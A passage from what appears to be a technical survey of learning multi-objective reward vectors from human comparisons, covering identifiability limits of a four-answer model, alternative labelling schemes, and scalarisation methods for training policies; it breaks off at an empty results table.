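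Some pairs of trajectories have the same relation under every rotation of the map. A lemma by Drago and colleagues implies that, with three objectives and a known scale, one trajectory dominates under every rotation if the conflict part is shorter than 0.41 times the size of S. If it is longer than 0.82 times the size of S, the pair is incomparable under every rotation. Between these limits, the relation depends on the rotation. If δ is equally likely to point in any direction, 18% of pairs always have a dominant trajectory, 58% are always incomparable, and 24% can be either. With two objectives, the two limits coincide, so no pairs fall between them.

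### A test on a grid

Drago and colleagues illustrated the theorem on a 5×5 grid with the target, top-row and obstacle objectives from Bianconi's thesis. In each of ten runs, they generated 5,000 comparisons of 20-step trajectories from MOBT itself and fitted a reward for every cell. They set γ to its true value of 0.5, which removed the scale ambiguity.

With only the target and top-row objectives, the fit recovered the target component almost exactly, and the top-row component had the right pattern apart from an added constant. The constant doesn't change how trajectories compare, because they all have the same number of steps. With all three objectives, part of the obstacle penalty appeared in the other two components, and the top-row component also rewarded the target cell.

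Rotation probably caused the leakage, since the two-objective runs used the same number of comparisons and the same fitting procedure but showed none. But the procedure was not guaranteed to find even a local minimum, so poor optimisation may have contributed. The published reward maps are averages over the ten runs, so if different runs ended at different rotations, averaging would have cancelled some of the distortion, and a single run could look worse. Before averaging, the researchers matched each learned component to the true objective it most resembled, which a designer who doesn't know the true objectives could not do.

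### What a good fit leaves uncertain

Testing the model on new comparisons would not reveal a wrong scale or rotation, because every version predicts the new answers equally well. Under MOBT, a good fit supports conclusions about total utility and relative amounts of conflict, such as one pair involving twice as much conflict as another. It does not show that a component is the labeller's idea of safety, or that a trip that dominates on the learned components also dominates on the labeller's actual objectives. An engineer who monitored the "safety" component to check that a car never gives up safety for speed might be watching a mixture of all three objectives.

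Whether this matters depends on how the learned rewards are used. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that finding a unique reward function is often unnecessary, because all the plausible ones may lead to the same outcome. Knox and colleagues similarly call a preference model identifiable if unlimited data would reveal a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. By this standard, MOBT is good enough for a designer who wants the policy with the highest total utility, but it can mislead one who wants the Pareto front.

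### Information that would settle the matter

Knowing the true relation for a single pair can help a lot. Suppose a designer shows the same drive at two speeds and is sure that the labeller sees no other difference. If a two-objective model with γ = 0.5 gives δ = (3.5, 0.5) for this pair, the correct value must be (4, 0), since the sum is reliable. The conflict parts are therefore too small by a factor of 4/3, and the labeller's γ is 0.375. The pair also shows that the first component is speed.

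With three objectives, the same pair would fix both the scale and the rotation, because any change other than a relabelling would spread a gain on one objective across several. The designer would still have to work out which of the other two components is safety and which is comfort. Each additional objective would require one more such pair. These pairs are hard to find, since a faster drive usually also feels less safe and less comfortable.

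Another option is to collect absolute judgements. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies a scalar model in which each response has an average utility and a spread. Comparisons alone cannot determine both, because multiplying all the averages and spreads by the same positive number leaves every comparison probability unchanged. The researchers add two labels per response, recording whether its utility exceeds each of two fixed thresholds. If the utility is normally distributed and exceeds 0 with probability 0.84 and 10 with probability 0.16, its average must be 5 and its spread about 5. In a simulation, the model recovered both quantities with these labels. For a reward vector, the labels would have to concern the separate objectives, because thresholds on the total would not show how it divides among them.

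Labellers could also judge each objective separately or compare trajectories under stated weights. Drago and colleagues say this would supply the information that plain comparisons lack.

### Which ambiguities are special to MOBT

Comparisons cannot determine the constant added to each objective's utility if the model uses only differences in utility, nor can they show which objective is which if the model treats all objectives alike. Other ambiguities depend on the model. In *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (2025), the labeller combines the objectives using hidden weights before choosing, so doubling the reward for speed, for example, and halving its weight does not change the labeller's choices. The paper defines identifiability as recovering the range of possible weights, not the objectives. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) allows the utilities of different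 options to vary together, and infinitely many parameter settings in its model give the same pairwise probabilities.

*Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes* (2023) uses dominance directly. A person selects the acceptable options from a set, and the algorithm searches for utility vectors under which the rejected options are the dominated ones. Rotating the objectives generally changes which options are dominated, so the choices can rule out many rotations. But stretching one objective without changing the order of its scores leaves the same options dominated, so we cannot infer the size of the differences between scores from error-free choices.

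Drago and colleagues conjecture that having four possible answers to a comparison limits how many objectives any method can recover satisfactorily, for example up to relabeling. The Bradley-Terry model recovers a single utility from two possible answers. MOBT uses four and does well with two objectives, but its guarantees weaken with three and are vacuous with more. Drago and colleagues have not proved that other models must have the same limit.

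Bianconi's Model B gives a reason to doubt that the number of possible answers alone limits what comparisons can reveal about the separate objectives. MOBT allows rotations because it measures conflict by a length, which rotation does not change, whereas Model B in effect compares the trajectories on each objective separately. Without the answer "equal", Model B gives "first is better" a probability of 0.25 for δ = (3, 0, 0) but 0.11 for the rotated version, (−1, 2, 2). When the differences are large, the logarithm of Model B's total over all sign patterns is close to |δ₁| + … + |δ_d|, which has a kink wherever the difference on one objective changes sign. With linear utilities and unlimited, sufficiently varied pairs, these kinks would reveal each objective, however many there were, unless some group of them cancelled out exactly. If there is a general limit, it must therefore come at least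 partly from restrictions on the model or the data.

This recovery works only if the labeller follows Model B. With two objectives, Model B and the length-based Model A can give nearly the same predictions, so a realistic dataset might not be enough to tell which one a labeller follows. A designer who chose Model B to avoid the rotations would then rely on an untested assumption about the labeller to separate the objectives.

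## Other questions to ask the labeller

In MOBT, the labeller gives one of four answers and never says which trip was faster or which was safer, so the separate objectives remain partly undetermined. Some researchers ask the labeller for more detail, such as a judgement under particular weights or on a single objective. Others keep the labeller's task simple and try to infer the objectives from ordinary choices.

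### A preference under stated weights

Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give the labeller a weight for each objective along with the two trajectories. The labeller might have to say which trip is better if speed counts for 70% and safety for 30%. "No preference" is also a possible answer, and it covers both equality and doubt. If w is the list of weights, which add up to 1, the model is

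P(first is better) = σ(w·δ), where w·δ = w₁δ₁ + … + w_dδ_d.

This is the Bradley-Terry model applied to a weighted sum. For the fast trip A = (6, 2) and the careful trip B = (2, 6), δ is (4, −4), and the answer depends on the weights:

| Weight on speed | Weight on safety | w·δ | Probability of preferring A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | −2 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 30% | 1.6 | 0.83 |

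Each row gives one linear equation for the two unknown components of δ, so any two rows are enough to find them. With d objectives, d suitably different weightings are enough. Unequal weights also make it possible to distinguish rotations of δ that MOBT cannot detect. MOBT gives δ = (3, 0, 0) and δ = (−1, 2, 2) the same probabilities, and so does this model if all three weights are equal. But with weights of 60%, 20% and 20%, the probability of preferring the first trajectory is 0.86 for δ = (3, 0, 0) and 0.55 for δ = (−1, 2, 2). Only the constant added to each objective's utility remains unknown.

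The reward is also easier to fit. If each objective is a weighted sum of known features, the loss is convex, unlike MOBT's. With two objectives and 25 features, 25 suitable pairs are enough if the labeller judges each pair under two weightings, whereas MOBT needs at least 325 pairs with distinct feature differences.

Drago and colleagues object that this question is too hard for people. A labeller has to score each trip's speed and safety and then combine the scores using someone else's weights.

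If people do this imperfectly, the learned objectives can be wrong even when the model fits perfectly. Suppose a labeller goes only halfway from equal weights to the stated ones, and so gives speed 70% when told to give it 90%. For δ = (5, −1), the labeller's weighted difference is 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 1 = 3.2. The algorithm, which assumes weights of 90% and 10%, can fit this with δ = (3.5, 0.5), since 0.9 × 3.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 is also 3.2. The same δ fits the labeller's answers under every other weighting. Both of its entries are positive, so a real conflict looks like dominance, as it does when MOBT's conflict sensitivity is set too high.

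The experiments by Mu and colleagues do not test whether people can apply the weights, because their labeller was a program that computed the weighted sums without error. In each round it labelled 300 pairs under ten weightings, giving 3,000 answers. A person taking five seconds per answer would need more than four hours per round.

Mu and colleagues compared their policies, which were trained on learned rewards, with those of an algorithm that received the true rewards. Both sets did about equally well in a treasure-hunting game with two objectives and a fruit-picking task with six. In a third task, with three objectives and rare rewards, the policies trained on learned rewards covered a smaller range of trade-offs. On a simulated three-lane highway, they did better. The program's answers came from the true rewards and could not contain extra information about the task, so this advantage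 probably came from how the learned rewards affected training.

### One objective at a time

If one objective gets all the weight, the labeller only has to say which trip is faster, for example, or which is safer. The labeller chooses the first trip on objective i with probability σ(δᵢ). Mu and colleagues proved that such questions are enough, in principle, to identify the whole Pareto front, whatever its shape.

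Drago and colleagues cite an example from language models: Safe RLHF, a 2024 method by Josef Dai and colleagues that uses one set of preferences for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. They also cite projects that collect feedback on different kinds of error, or ratings of several qualities of each response.

An algorithm can fit each objective separately, so it cannot mix them up, however many there are. But the labeller has to give one answer per objective for every pair. The answers also show directly whether the objectives conflict. If a labeller says that A was faster and B was safer, the algorithm doesn't need a fourth answer to learn that A and B are incomparable.

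However, these answers do not show how much safety the labeller would give up for speed, because the scale of each learned objective reflects how reliably labellers judge it, not how much they care about it. If labellers can easily tell which trip was faster but often misjudge which was safer, the learned differences in speed will be large and those in safety small, even if safety matters more to them.

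#### A labeller for each objective

Different people may be better at judging different objectives. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that picks up objects. Anyone can see whether it succeeded, but judging the stability of its grip or the wear on its parts takes an expert. LEMUR therefore fits a separate reward to each labeller's comparisons and treats these rewards as the components of a vector.

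Each component is then one labeller's overall utility, which may itself combine several objectives. Suppose one labeller gives speed 80% of the weight and safety 20%, and another does the reverse. For δ = (5, −1) in speed and safety, their utility differences are 3.8 and 0.2. Both prefer the first trip, so it dominates on the learned vector even though it is less safe. Dominance on this vector means that the labellers agree, but it means that the objectives agree only if each labeller judges a single objective.

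LEMUR's main version also uses stated weights. Each labeller has a typical weighting of the underlying objectives, and each question uses a weighting chosen at random close to it. Someone must therefore know the typical weighting in advance. Adikari and colleagues found that the method still learned effective compromises when they replaced this part with ordinary reward models, one per labeller.

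In the main experiments, two scripted labellers with conflicting goals each answered 3,900 questions by default and at most 5,200. Some tasks involved making simulated robots run or hop, where one labeller favoured speed and the other low energy use. The rank correlation between learned and true rewards across states was 0.95 for the hopping robot, 0.71 for the running robot and 0.52 for a robot arm closing a drawer.

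The researchers compared LEMUR with the method of Mu and colleagues, which was trained on both labellers' answers together. They compared hypervolume, the volume of outcomes that a set of policies dominates, measured from a fixed poor outcome. LEMUR's hypervolume was 62% larger in the hopping robot task. In the other three tasks, the two methods were within one standard deviation of each other, and LEMUR had the lower average in two of them.

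Adikari and colleagues attribute LEMUR's advantage to the harm from pooling conflicting answers. But scripted labellers who follow the stated weights would agree whenever they received the same weights, so pooling their answers need not cause contradictions. This may be why the two methods had such similar results in most tasks.

Pooling answers clearly does harm when the model doesn't receive the weights. Two of the paper's authors labelled videos of the running robot, one preferring fast movement and the other calm movement. Each judged 200 pairs of short videos in under 30 minutes. A policy trained only on the first person's answers took long, bounding strides, and one trained only on the second's moved in a low crouch. Any single reward fitted to both sets of answers would have to blend the two styles. The test also shows that the question is quick to answer, although both labellers already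 knew the method well.

#### Learning the trade-offs separately

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that learns the trade-offs between values in a second step. First, experts compare trajectories on one value at a time, such as efficiency or sustainability, and the algorithm fits a reward to each value. Then the algorithm infers from a particular person's behaviour how much weight that person gives to each value.

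In one example, a driver can take a short route through a congested city centre or a slightly slower highway that uses less fuel. The city route scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, and the highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability gets −5.6 from the city route and −5.4 from the highway, so they take the highway. Any driver who gives efficiency less than 2.67 times the weight of sustainability would do the same. One choice therefore only sets a limit on the ratio of the weights, and the algorithm needs choices between many different routes to narrow it down.

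The example also shows why a weight means little without a unit. If we measure time in units half as long, all the efficiency scores double. A driver with weights of 2 and 1 would now get −9.2 from the city route and −9.6 from the highway, and so choose the city. Stated weights have the same problem, since a labeller told to count speed for 70% needs to know how to compare a minute saved with a close call.

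Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that people understand the values in roughly the same way and differ only in how they weight them. This is reasonable for fuel consumption but less so for fairness, which some people take to mean equal shares and others a balance of give and take. They also assume that people choose rationally according to a weighted sum of the values. They tested the method in two simulations, one of firefighting and one of route choice on a road network based on Shanghai's. In the second, the values were correlated, which makes a driver's weights harder to infer.

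### Weights the labeller keeps private

The ordinary question, which of two trajectories is better, requires the least effort. In *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, the labeller answers it using private weights w on the objectives. They prefer one trajectory to the other with probability σ(η w·δ), where η measures how consistent they are. Apart from η, this is the same formula as for stated weights, but the algorithm doesn't know w.

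If the learner knows neither the weights nor the rewards, the comparisons reveal only the weighted sum. Suppose the labeller's weights are 0.3 for speed and 0.7 for safety. Trip A = (6, 2) then has a weighted sum of 3.2, and trip C = (5, 1) has 2.2. Scores of (3.2, 3.2) for A and (2.2, 2.2) for C would lead to the same choices. If every trip were scored this way, no two trips would be incomparable. Scores of (−1, 5) for A also give 3.2, but they would make A incomparable with C = (5, 1), although A dominates C with its true scores. The choices therefore don't reveal whether the objectives conflict.

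More labellers would help only partly. Each labeller with different private weights adds another weighted sum, but we still can't tell from the data how much each objective contributes to any of these sums.

The paper aims to recover both the rewards and the range of possible weights, but its proofs treat the difference vectors as known, and its full algorithm takes the rewards as an input. This leaves a standard logistic regression problem, with the differences as the data and the weights as the unknowns. The number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to d/ε², where ε is the acceptable error, so halving the error takes four times as many comparisons.

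The main experiment uses a simulated thermostat that balances energy use against comfort. The simulated labeller's true weights were 0.3 and 0.7, and the average estimate over 20 runs was 0.232 and 0.768. In a comparison with other methods over 10 runs, the method's total error in the two weights was 0.136, compared with 0.139 for ordinary logistic regression, which fits a single set of weights. The more elaborate method was therefore barely more accurate.

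That method also refits the model to resampled data to get a range of weights, which it uses to find several policies instead of one. But the simulated labeller had a single fixed set of weights, so the range reflects statistical uncertainty. With more data, the range would shrink towards a point and the policies would become less varied.

These problems matter less when the rewards are already known. For example, a thermostat can measure energy use and temperature directly, so a few easy comparisons can show how a household wants to balance them.

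### Labellers from unknown groups

Many existing datasets contain only ordinary comparisons from many people and don't record who gave which answer. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) tries to recover a separate reward or policy for each group of like-minded labellers in such data.

One method treats every comparison as an objective. A candidate reward passes a comparison if it ranks the two trajectories as the labeller did. A candidate is dominated if another passes all the same comparisons and at least one more. At this stage, the method uses no probability formula for the answers.

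The algorithm starts with random candidates and chooses among them by lexicase selection. It shuffles the comparisons, takes the first one and removes every candidate that fails it, unless all of them fail. It repeats this with the next comparison until one candidate is left or the comparisons run out. After many selections, each with a new shuffle, it makes small random changes to the selected candidates and selects again.

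For example, suppose safety-minded labellers prefer B to A and B to C, while speed-minded labellers prefer A to B and C to B. The candidate rewards are speed, safety and the sum of the two. If a comparison from a speed-minded labeller comes first, only the speed reward agrees with it. If B over A comes first, only safety agrees. If B over C comes first, both safety and the sum agree, but the sum is eliminated later because it ties A with B. The algorithm therefore selects speed half the time and safety half the time. Fitting one reward to all four comparisons would instead rate the trips equally, because each preference has an opposite.

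Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues proved that if labellers make no mistakes, the best policy for each group is Pareto-optimal with respect to the comparisons. But this can fail when the groups have compared only a few pairs. Suppose the safety-minded group has said only that B is better than the slow, dangerous trip D, and the speed-minded group only that A is better than B. A reward with 60% of its weight on speed and 40% on safety passes both comparisons, so it dominates the pure safety reward, which passes only the first.

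Mistakes are a bigger problem, because each wrong answer becomes an objective too. Suppose one answer in ten is wrong, the first ten comparisons all come from one group, and some other candidate passes each comparison. The group's true reward then has only a 35% chance of passing all ten. Contradictory answers from other groups lower that chance further.

The method does keep each group's scores together, whereas the distributional models of Siththaranjan and colleagues estimate a distribution of utilities for each item separately. Suppose one group of labellers scores three stretches of road 1, 1 and 0, and an equally large group scores them 0, 0 and 1. Every stretch has the same distribution of scores. But a trip over the first two gives one group 2 and the other 0, while a trip over the last two gives each group 1. The second trip is fairer, but the separate distributions don't show this.

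Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues report better results than earlier methods in four settings, including a simulated robot arm that must balance speed and safety and a language model that must detect jailbreaks. Their method produces a set of complete rewards without labels, so a designer still has to work out which group each one represents.

### Every acceptable option

A labeller can also select all the acceptable trajectories from a set. *Learning Choice Functions via Pareto-Embeddings* (Pfannschmidt and Hüllermeier, 2020) interprets the selected options as those that no other option in the set dominates. A labeller who judges trips A, B, C and D by dominance would select A and B.

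This answer gives more information than a single comparison. It implies that neither A nor B dominates the other, and that C and D are each dominated by at least one of them, though it doesn't show which. With only two options, selecting both could mean that they are equal or incomparable. Larger sets can separate the two cases, as in Eliaz and Ok's argument about adding a slightly better version of A.

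Pfannschmidt and Hüllermeier train a model to give each option a vector of utilities, with a penalty whenever a selected option is dominated or a rejected one is not. *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes* models each utility with a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. The algorithm starts with a distribution over what each utility might look like and updates it with the observed choices. As *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) explains, the updated distribution gives a probability for every possible selection from a new set of options, and with a single utility the method reduces to ordinary preference learning. *Choice functions based multi-objective Bayesian optimisation* (2021) applies the same idea to Bayesian optimisation, a way of searching for good options without evaluating many of them.

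Such choices reveal less as the number of objectives grows. With five trips and two independent objectives, an average of 2.3 trips are undominated, so the labeller rejects more than half on average. With ten independent objectives, the chance that any of the five trips dominates another is at most 2%, so the labeller would almost always select all five and the algorithm would learn almost nothing.

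People may also select options by a different rule. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) distinguishes choices that dominance can explain from a less demanding kind, called pseudo-rationalisable, in which a person selects every option that is best by at least one standard. Given A = (6, 2), B = (2, 6) and a compromise M = (4, 4), a labeller who judges this way selects A as the fastest and B as the safest, and rejects M. An algorithm that assumes dominance would wrongly conclude that A or B is at least as good as M on both objectives. Other labellers may select everything that is good enough, including C, which A dominates. The instructions therefore need to explain what "acceptable" means.

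Looking at more options takes longer, too. Five short responses from a language model fit on a screen, but a labeller watching five long drives may forget the first before seeing the last.

### Choosing a question

| What the labeller does | Model of the answers | What unlimited answers reveal | Main difficulty for the labeller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives one of four answers | softmax of four scores | total utility, and conflict up to scale and, with three or more objectives, rotation | telling "equal" from "incomparable" |
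| Compares under stated weights | σ(w·δ), w known | every objective, on a common scale | applying numerical weights |
| Compares on each objective | σ(δᵢ) for each i | every objective, each on its own scale | one answer per objective |
| Compares using private weights | σ(η w·δ), w unknown | the weighted sum only, or the weights if the rewards are known | none beyond an ordinary comparison |
| Compares as a member of an unknown group | pass or fail | candidate rewards for the groups, if answers are free of errors | none beyond an ordinary comparison |
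| Selects every acceptable option | selected options are undominated | which options dominate which, but not by how much | viewing several options at once |

When people can judge the objectives one by one, asking for a separate comparison on each is the safest way to learn a reward vector. This method places no limit on the number of objectives and requires no arithmetic from the labeller. If the designer also needs the trade-offs, they can be learned from some overall choices between trajectories, as in the work of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues. Asking for weights directly gives the same information in fewer steps, but suits a program or a trained analyst better than an ordinary labeller.

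Private weights are a good model when instruments measure every objective and only the balance between the objectives is unknown. For an old dataset of anonymous comparisons, looking for hidden groups may be the only option. If a dataset records who gave each answer, fitting one reward per person is simpler and is less affected by mistakes. Choice sets work best when there are two or three objectives and people can take in the options quickly.

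The four-answer question is most useful when the designer mainly wants to know the total utility and where the objectives conflict. It takes one answer per pair and requires no scores or weights. Drago and colleagues already assume that the labeller knows which objectives matter, so a designer could also ask which trip was better on each objective, but only when the labeller answers "incomparable". If utilities are linear in known features and the pairs are varied enough, these extra answers would rule out the rotations and determine the scale of the conflict.

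## From a learned reward vector to policies

A learned reward vector scores trajectories, but an agent needs a policy. Comparing policies by their average utility vectors usually leaves a Pareto front rather than a single best policy, so a designer or user has to pick one from the front.

### Ranking trajectories does not rank policies

If each policy always produced one particular trajectory, ranking the trajectories would also rank the policies. When a policy can produce different trajectories by chance, comparing policies also requires knowing how much better one trajectory is than another, even with a single objective. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback* gives an example with three trajectories, ranked from best to worst. A cautious policy produces the best trajectory half the time and the middle one otherwise. A risky policy produces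 the best one 80% of the time and the worst one 20% of the time.

| Utilities (best, middle, worst) | Average for the cautious policy | Average for the risky policy |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 0 | 3 | 3.2 |
| 4, 2, −2 | 3 | 2.8 |

Both rows rank the trajectories in the same order, but the better policy is different.

The risky policy is better as long as the worst trajectory's utility is above −1, which is less than 3 points below the middle one's. A labeller who never made mistakes would give the same answers whether that utility was above or below −1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 3 means that the labeller picks the middle trajectory over the worst one 95% of the time. The choice of policy therefore depends on whether the labeller gets this comparison wrong more or less often than about one time in 20. An algorithm needs many answers to estimate that rate, and the utility gap it infers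 is only as accurate as its model of the labeller's mistakes.

Some policies can be ranked without utilities. A policy's total at each place in the ranking is its probability of producing the trajectory in that place or a better one. The paper proves that one policy is at least as good as another under every utility that fits the ranking if and only if its total is at least as high at every place. The totals are 50%, 100% and 100% for the cautious policy and 80%, 80% and 100% for the risky one, so neither is at least as good as the other under every such utility. A policy that produced the best trajectory 80% of the time and the middle one otherwise would beat both.

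A complete ranking of trajectories thus gives only a partial ranking of policies. When the labeller also leaves some trajectories incomparable, the test must succeed for every complete ranking that agrees with the clear preferences. Ten trajectories have up to 3.6 million such rankings.

Standard training also needs a reward for each step, and per-step rewards may not reproduce the utilities of whole trajectories exactly. The same paper chooses the utilities and the rewards together to minimise the squared difference between them. The utilities and the rewards each give a front. If the total squared difference is η and there are m objectives, then for every policy on one front, the other front has a policy whose shortfalls across the objectives add up to at most 2√(mη). With two objectives, utilities between 0 and 1 and η = 0.01, this limit is about 0.28.

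### Training on a weighted sum

The usual way to find policies on the front is to give each objective a weight, train a policy on the weighted sum, and repeat with other weights. If all the weights are positive, no other policy dominates the one with the highest weighted sum. However, some undominated policies don't have the highest sum under any choice of weights.

Suppose an agent can reach three outcomes, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45). None dominates another. With weight w on the first objective and 1 − w on the second, their weighted sums are w, 1 − w and 0.45. Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so maximizing the weighted sum never selects the balanced outcome.

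*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) explains this geometrically. If we plot the outcomes as points, the weights set the slope of a straight line that slides in from the far corner until it touches a point. The line can touch only points that stick out, and (0.45, 0.45) does not, because it lies behind the segment joining the other two.

A balanced outcome of (0.55, 0.55) would stick out, but only weights between 45% and 55% would select it. If a designer tried weights from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%, only one of the eleven training runs would find it. *SURF* (2026) looks for weights that spread the resulting policies evenly along the front. An older method, Optimistic Linear Support, starts with the extreme weights and then tries the weights at which the policies found so far score equally. In this example, it would try 50% on its third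 run and find the balanced outcome.

#### Mixing policies at random

A policy that tosses a coin at the start to choose between (1, 0) and (0, 1) averages (0.5, 0.5), which dominates (0.45, 0.45). Mixing two policies this way can reach any point on the line between them, so the front of averages is convex and has no dent. As Drago and colleagues note, weighted sums can then recover all of it.

They still give little control over which part. With equal weights, the two extremes and all their mixtures have the same weighted sum, 0.5, so training could return any of them. With any other weights, it returns one of the extremes.

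Every run also scores zero on one objective, even though the average is (0.5, 0.5). This may suit the taxi company described earlier, but each passenger gets either a fast trip or a safe one. If we judge each trip by the lower of its two scores, the coin toss scores 0 every time and the balanced outcome scores 0.45. Similarly, a chatbot that fully answered half of all risky questions and refused the rest might have balanced average scores without giving any balanced answers.

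The dent is less of a problem in language-model training because training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, as in *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026). With the most common penalty, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(score/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the three outcomes are responses that the original model gives equally often, and the weights are equal. The trained model then gives the balanced response 23% of the time if β = 0.1, but only 0.3% if β = 0.01.

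### Tchebycheff scalarisation

Turning a utility vector into one number is called scalarisation, and a weighted sum is only one way to do it. Tchebycheff scalarisation looks at the objective that is doing worst. The designer sets an ideal point z, made up of the best achievable value on each objective, and training minimises the largest weighted shortfall from it:

max over i of wᵢ(zᵢ − uᵢ).

With z = (1, 1) and equal weights, the balanced outcome now comes first.

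| Outcome | Weighted sum (higher is better) | Largest weighted shortfall (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.45, 0.45) | 0.45 | 0.275 |

It stays first as long as the weight on the first objective is between about 36% and 64%.

The result depends on whether the designer averages before or after computing the shortfall. If the designer averages the utilities first, the coin toss has utilities of (0.5, 0.5) and a shortfall of 0.25, so it beats the balanced outcome. But if the designer computes the shortfall for each run, the coin toss has an average shortfall of 0.5 and the balanced outcome wins.

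Each trajectory receives a single score, which ordinary reinforcement learning can maximise. However, the score depends on the trajectory's total on each objective, so it usually cannot be split into rewards for each step. This matters less for language models, since developers often score a response only once it is complete.

Drago and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Shuang Qiu and others, who favoured Tchebycheff scalarisation because it can find every Pareto-optimal policy and allows control of the result through the weights. In practice, the method can make training unstable because only the worst objective affects the largest shortfall, so the direction of training can change abruptly when a different objective becomes the worst.

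A smooth version replaces the maximum with a formula that gives every objective some influence. In the *GraphAllocBench* (2026) experiments, it was the most robust of the scalarisations tested when the front had deep dents. The ideal point was unknown, so the researchers estimated it and updated the estimate during training. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Murillo-González, Ali and Liu, 2026) adjusts the smoothness as a robot learns. The method stays close to the exact maximum when the objectives call for similar changes to the policy, and becomes smoother when they conflict.

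### Which policies survive an ambiguous reward

These methods assume the utility vectors are correct. A vector learned with MOBT may have conflict parts of the wrong size and, with three or more objectives, may also be rotated. Drago and colleagues worked out how these errors affect policies trained on weighted sums, assuming the learned model reproduces the labeller's answer probabilities exactly.

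The answers to the comparisons determine the sum of the objectives, so equal weights on the learned objectives rank policies in the same order as equal weights on the true ones. The learned objectives can therefore always be used to identify the policy with the highest aggregate utility.

Other weights do not have the effect the designer intended. Let c be the labeller's true conflict sensitivity γ divided by the value the designer fixed. With two objectives, each effective weight is c times as far from 50% as the weight the designer chose. The table shows the effect of putting 90% on the learned speed component and 10% on safety.

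| Designer's γ | c | Effective weight on true speed | Effective weight on true safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| equal to the labeller's | 1 | 90% | 10% |
| twice the labeller's | 0.5 | 70% | 30% |
| half the labeller's | 2 | 130% | −30% |

In the last row, training rewards the car for being dangerous, which is a good reason to follow Drago and colleagues' advice to err on the high side when unsure of γ. With two objectives and c no greater than 1, every policy that is best for some weighting of the learned objectives is also best for some weighting of the true ones.

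Training may miss part of the front. At c = 0.5, the effective weight on speed cannot exceed 75%. A reckless trip F = (6.4, 0.4) has a higher weighted sum than the fast trip A = (6, 2) only if speed gets more than 80% of the weight, so no weights on the learned vector would select F. In the learned vector, A becomes (5, 3) and F becomes (4.9, 1.9), so A appears to dominate F. Few passengers would want F, but if the components were in the opposite order, the same error would hide an exceptionally safe trip.

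#### Three objectives

With three objectives, the half-turn described earlier gives a first component that penalises speed. Training a policy on this component alone would reward slow driving, even when it was no safer or more comfortable.

Weights close to equal avoid this problem. No rotation can make an effective weight negative if the weighting is within 1/√6 (about 0.41) of (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). This limit allows one objective to have up to two-thirds of the weight if the other two share the rest equally. About 60% of all possible weightings are within the limit, and every policy trained on a weighting strictly inside it is Pareto-optimal.

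Outside this region, Drago and colleagues proved a weaker guarantee. Let B be the largest range of any true objective across all policies, and r the distance of the weights from equal. Then no other policy can be better on all three objectives by more than

ηB/(1 + η), where η is the larger of 0 and √(2/3)·c·r − 1/3.

The worst case is c = 1 with all the weight on one component, which gives r = √(2/3) and η = 1/3. The policy may then fall short by up to a quarter of B on every objective at once. If c is 0.5 or less, η is zero for all weights, and no other policy can be better on every objective. A designer can reduce this risk by setting γ at least twice as high as the labeller's, but training will then cover less of the front.

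A policy can be Pareto-optimal without being the one the user asked for. Suppose a user gives speed 60% of the weight and safety and comfort 20% each. If the learned vector is off by a half-turn, the effective weights are 7%, 47% and 47%. The resulting policy is still Pareto-optimal, but it puts little weight on speed.

The safe region shrinks as the number of objectives, d, grows. When all the other objectives have equal weights, one objective can have at most 2/d of the total weight, which is 20% for ten objectives.

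### Training language models on several rewards

Language-model developers face the same choice between objectives, but they usually start with separate rewards or labels for each one. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) notes that most studies combine the rewards into one number, using weights that are either fixed or change during training.

Three recent methods handle conflicting objectives in different ways. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) puts the rewards on a common scale before adding them. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes RACO, which corrects training steps that would help one objective but harm another. *ParetoHqD* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains on responses that score near the Pareto front. None of the three learns a reward vector from comparisons, since GDPO and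 ParetoHqD combine given rewards and RACO trains directly on separate preference labels for each objective.

#### GDPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular training algorithm, samples several responses to the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages the response. When there are several rewards, developers usually add them up before computing the advantage.

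GRPO adds the rewards before normalising them, which can hide differences between responses. Suppose there are two responses and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. If one response earns neither reward, GRPO gives it an advantage of −0.71 and gives the other 0.71, whether the other earns one reward or both. GDPO normalises each reward separately and then adds the results, which gives 1.41 and −1.41 when the better response earns both. GDPO then rescales the advantages across the whole batch of questions.

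*Decomposer* (2026) points out that adding the rewards first also lets a reward with a wide spread outweigh the others. In one of Liu and colleagues' tasks, the reward for using software tools correctly ranged from −3 to 3, while the reward for correct formatting was 0 or 1.

The table gives results for that task and for AIME, a mathematics competition. For AIME, the second reward was for responses under 4,000 tokens (word fragments).

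| Task and model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
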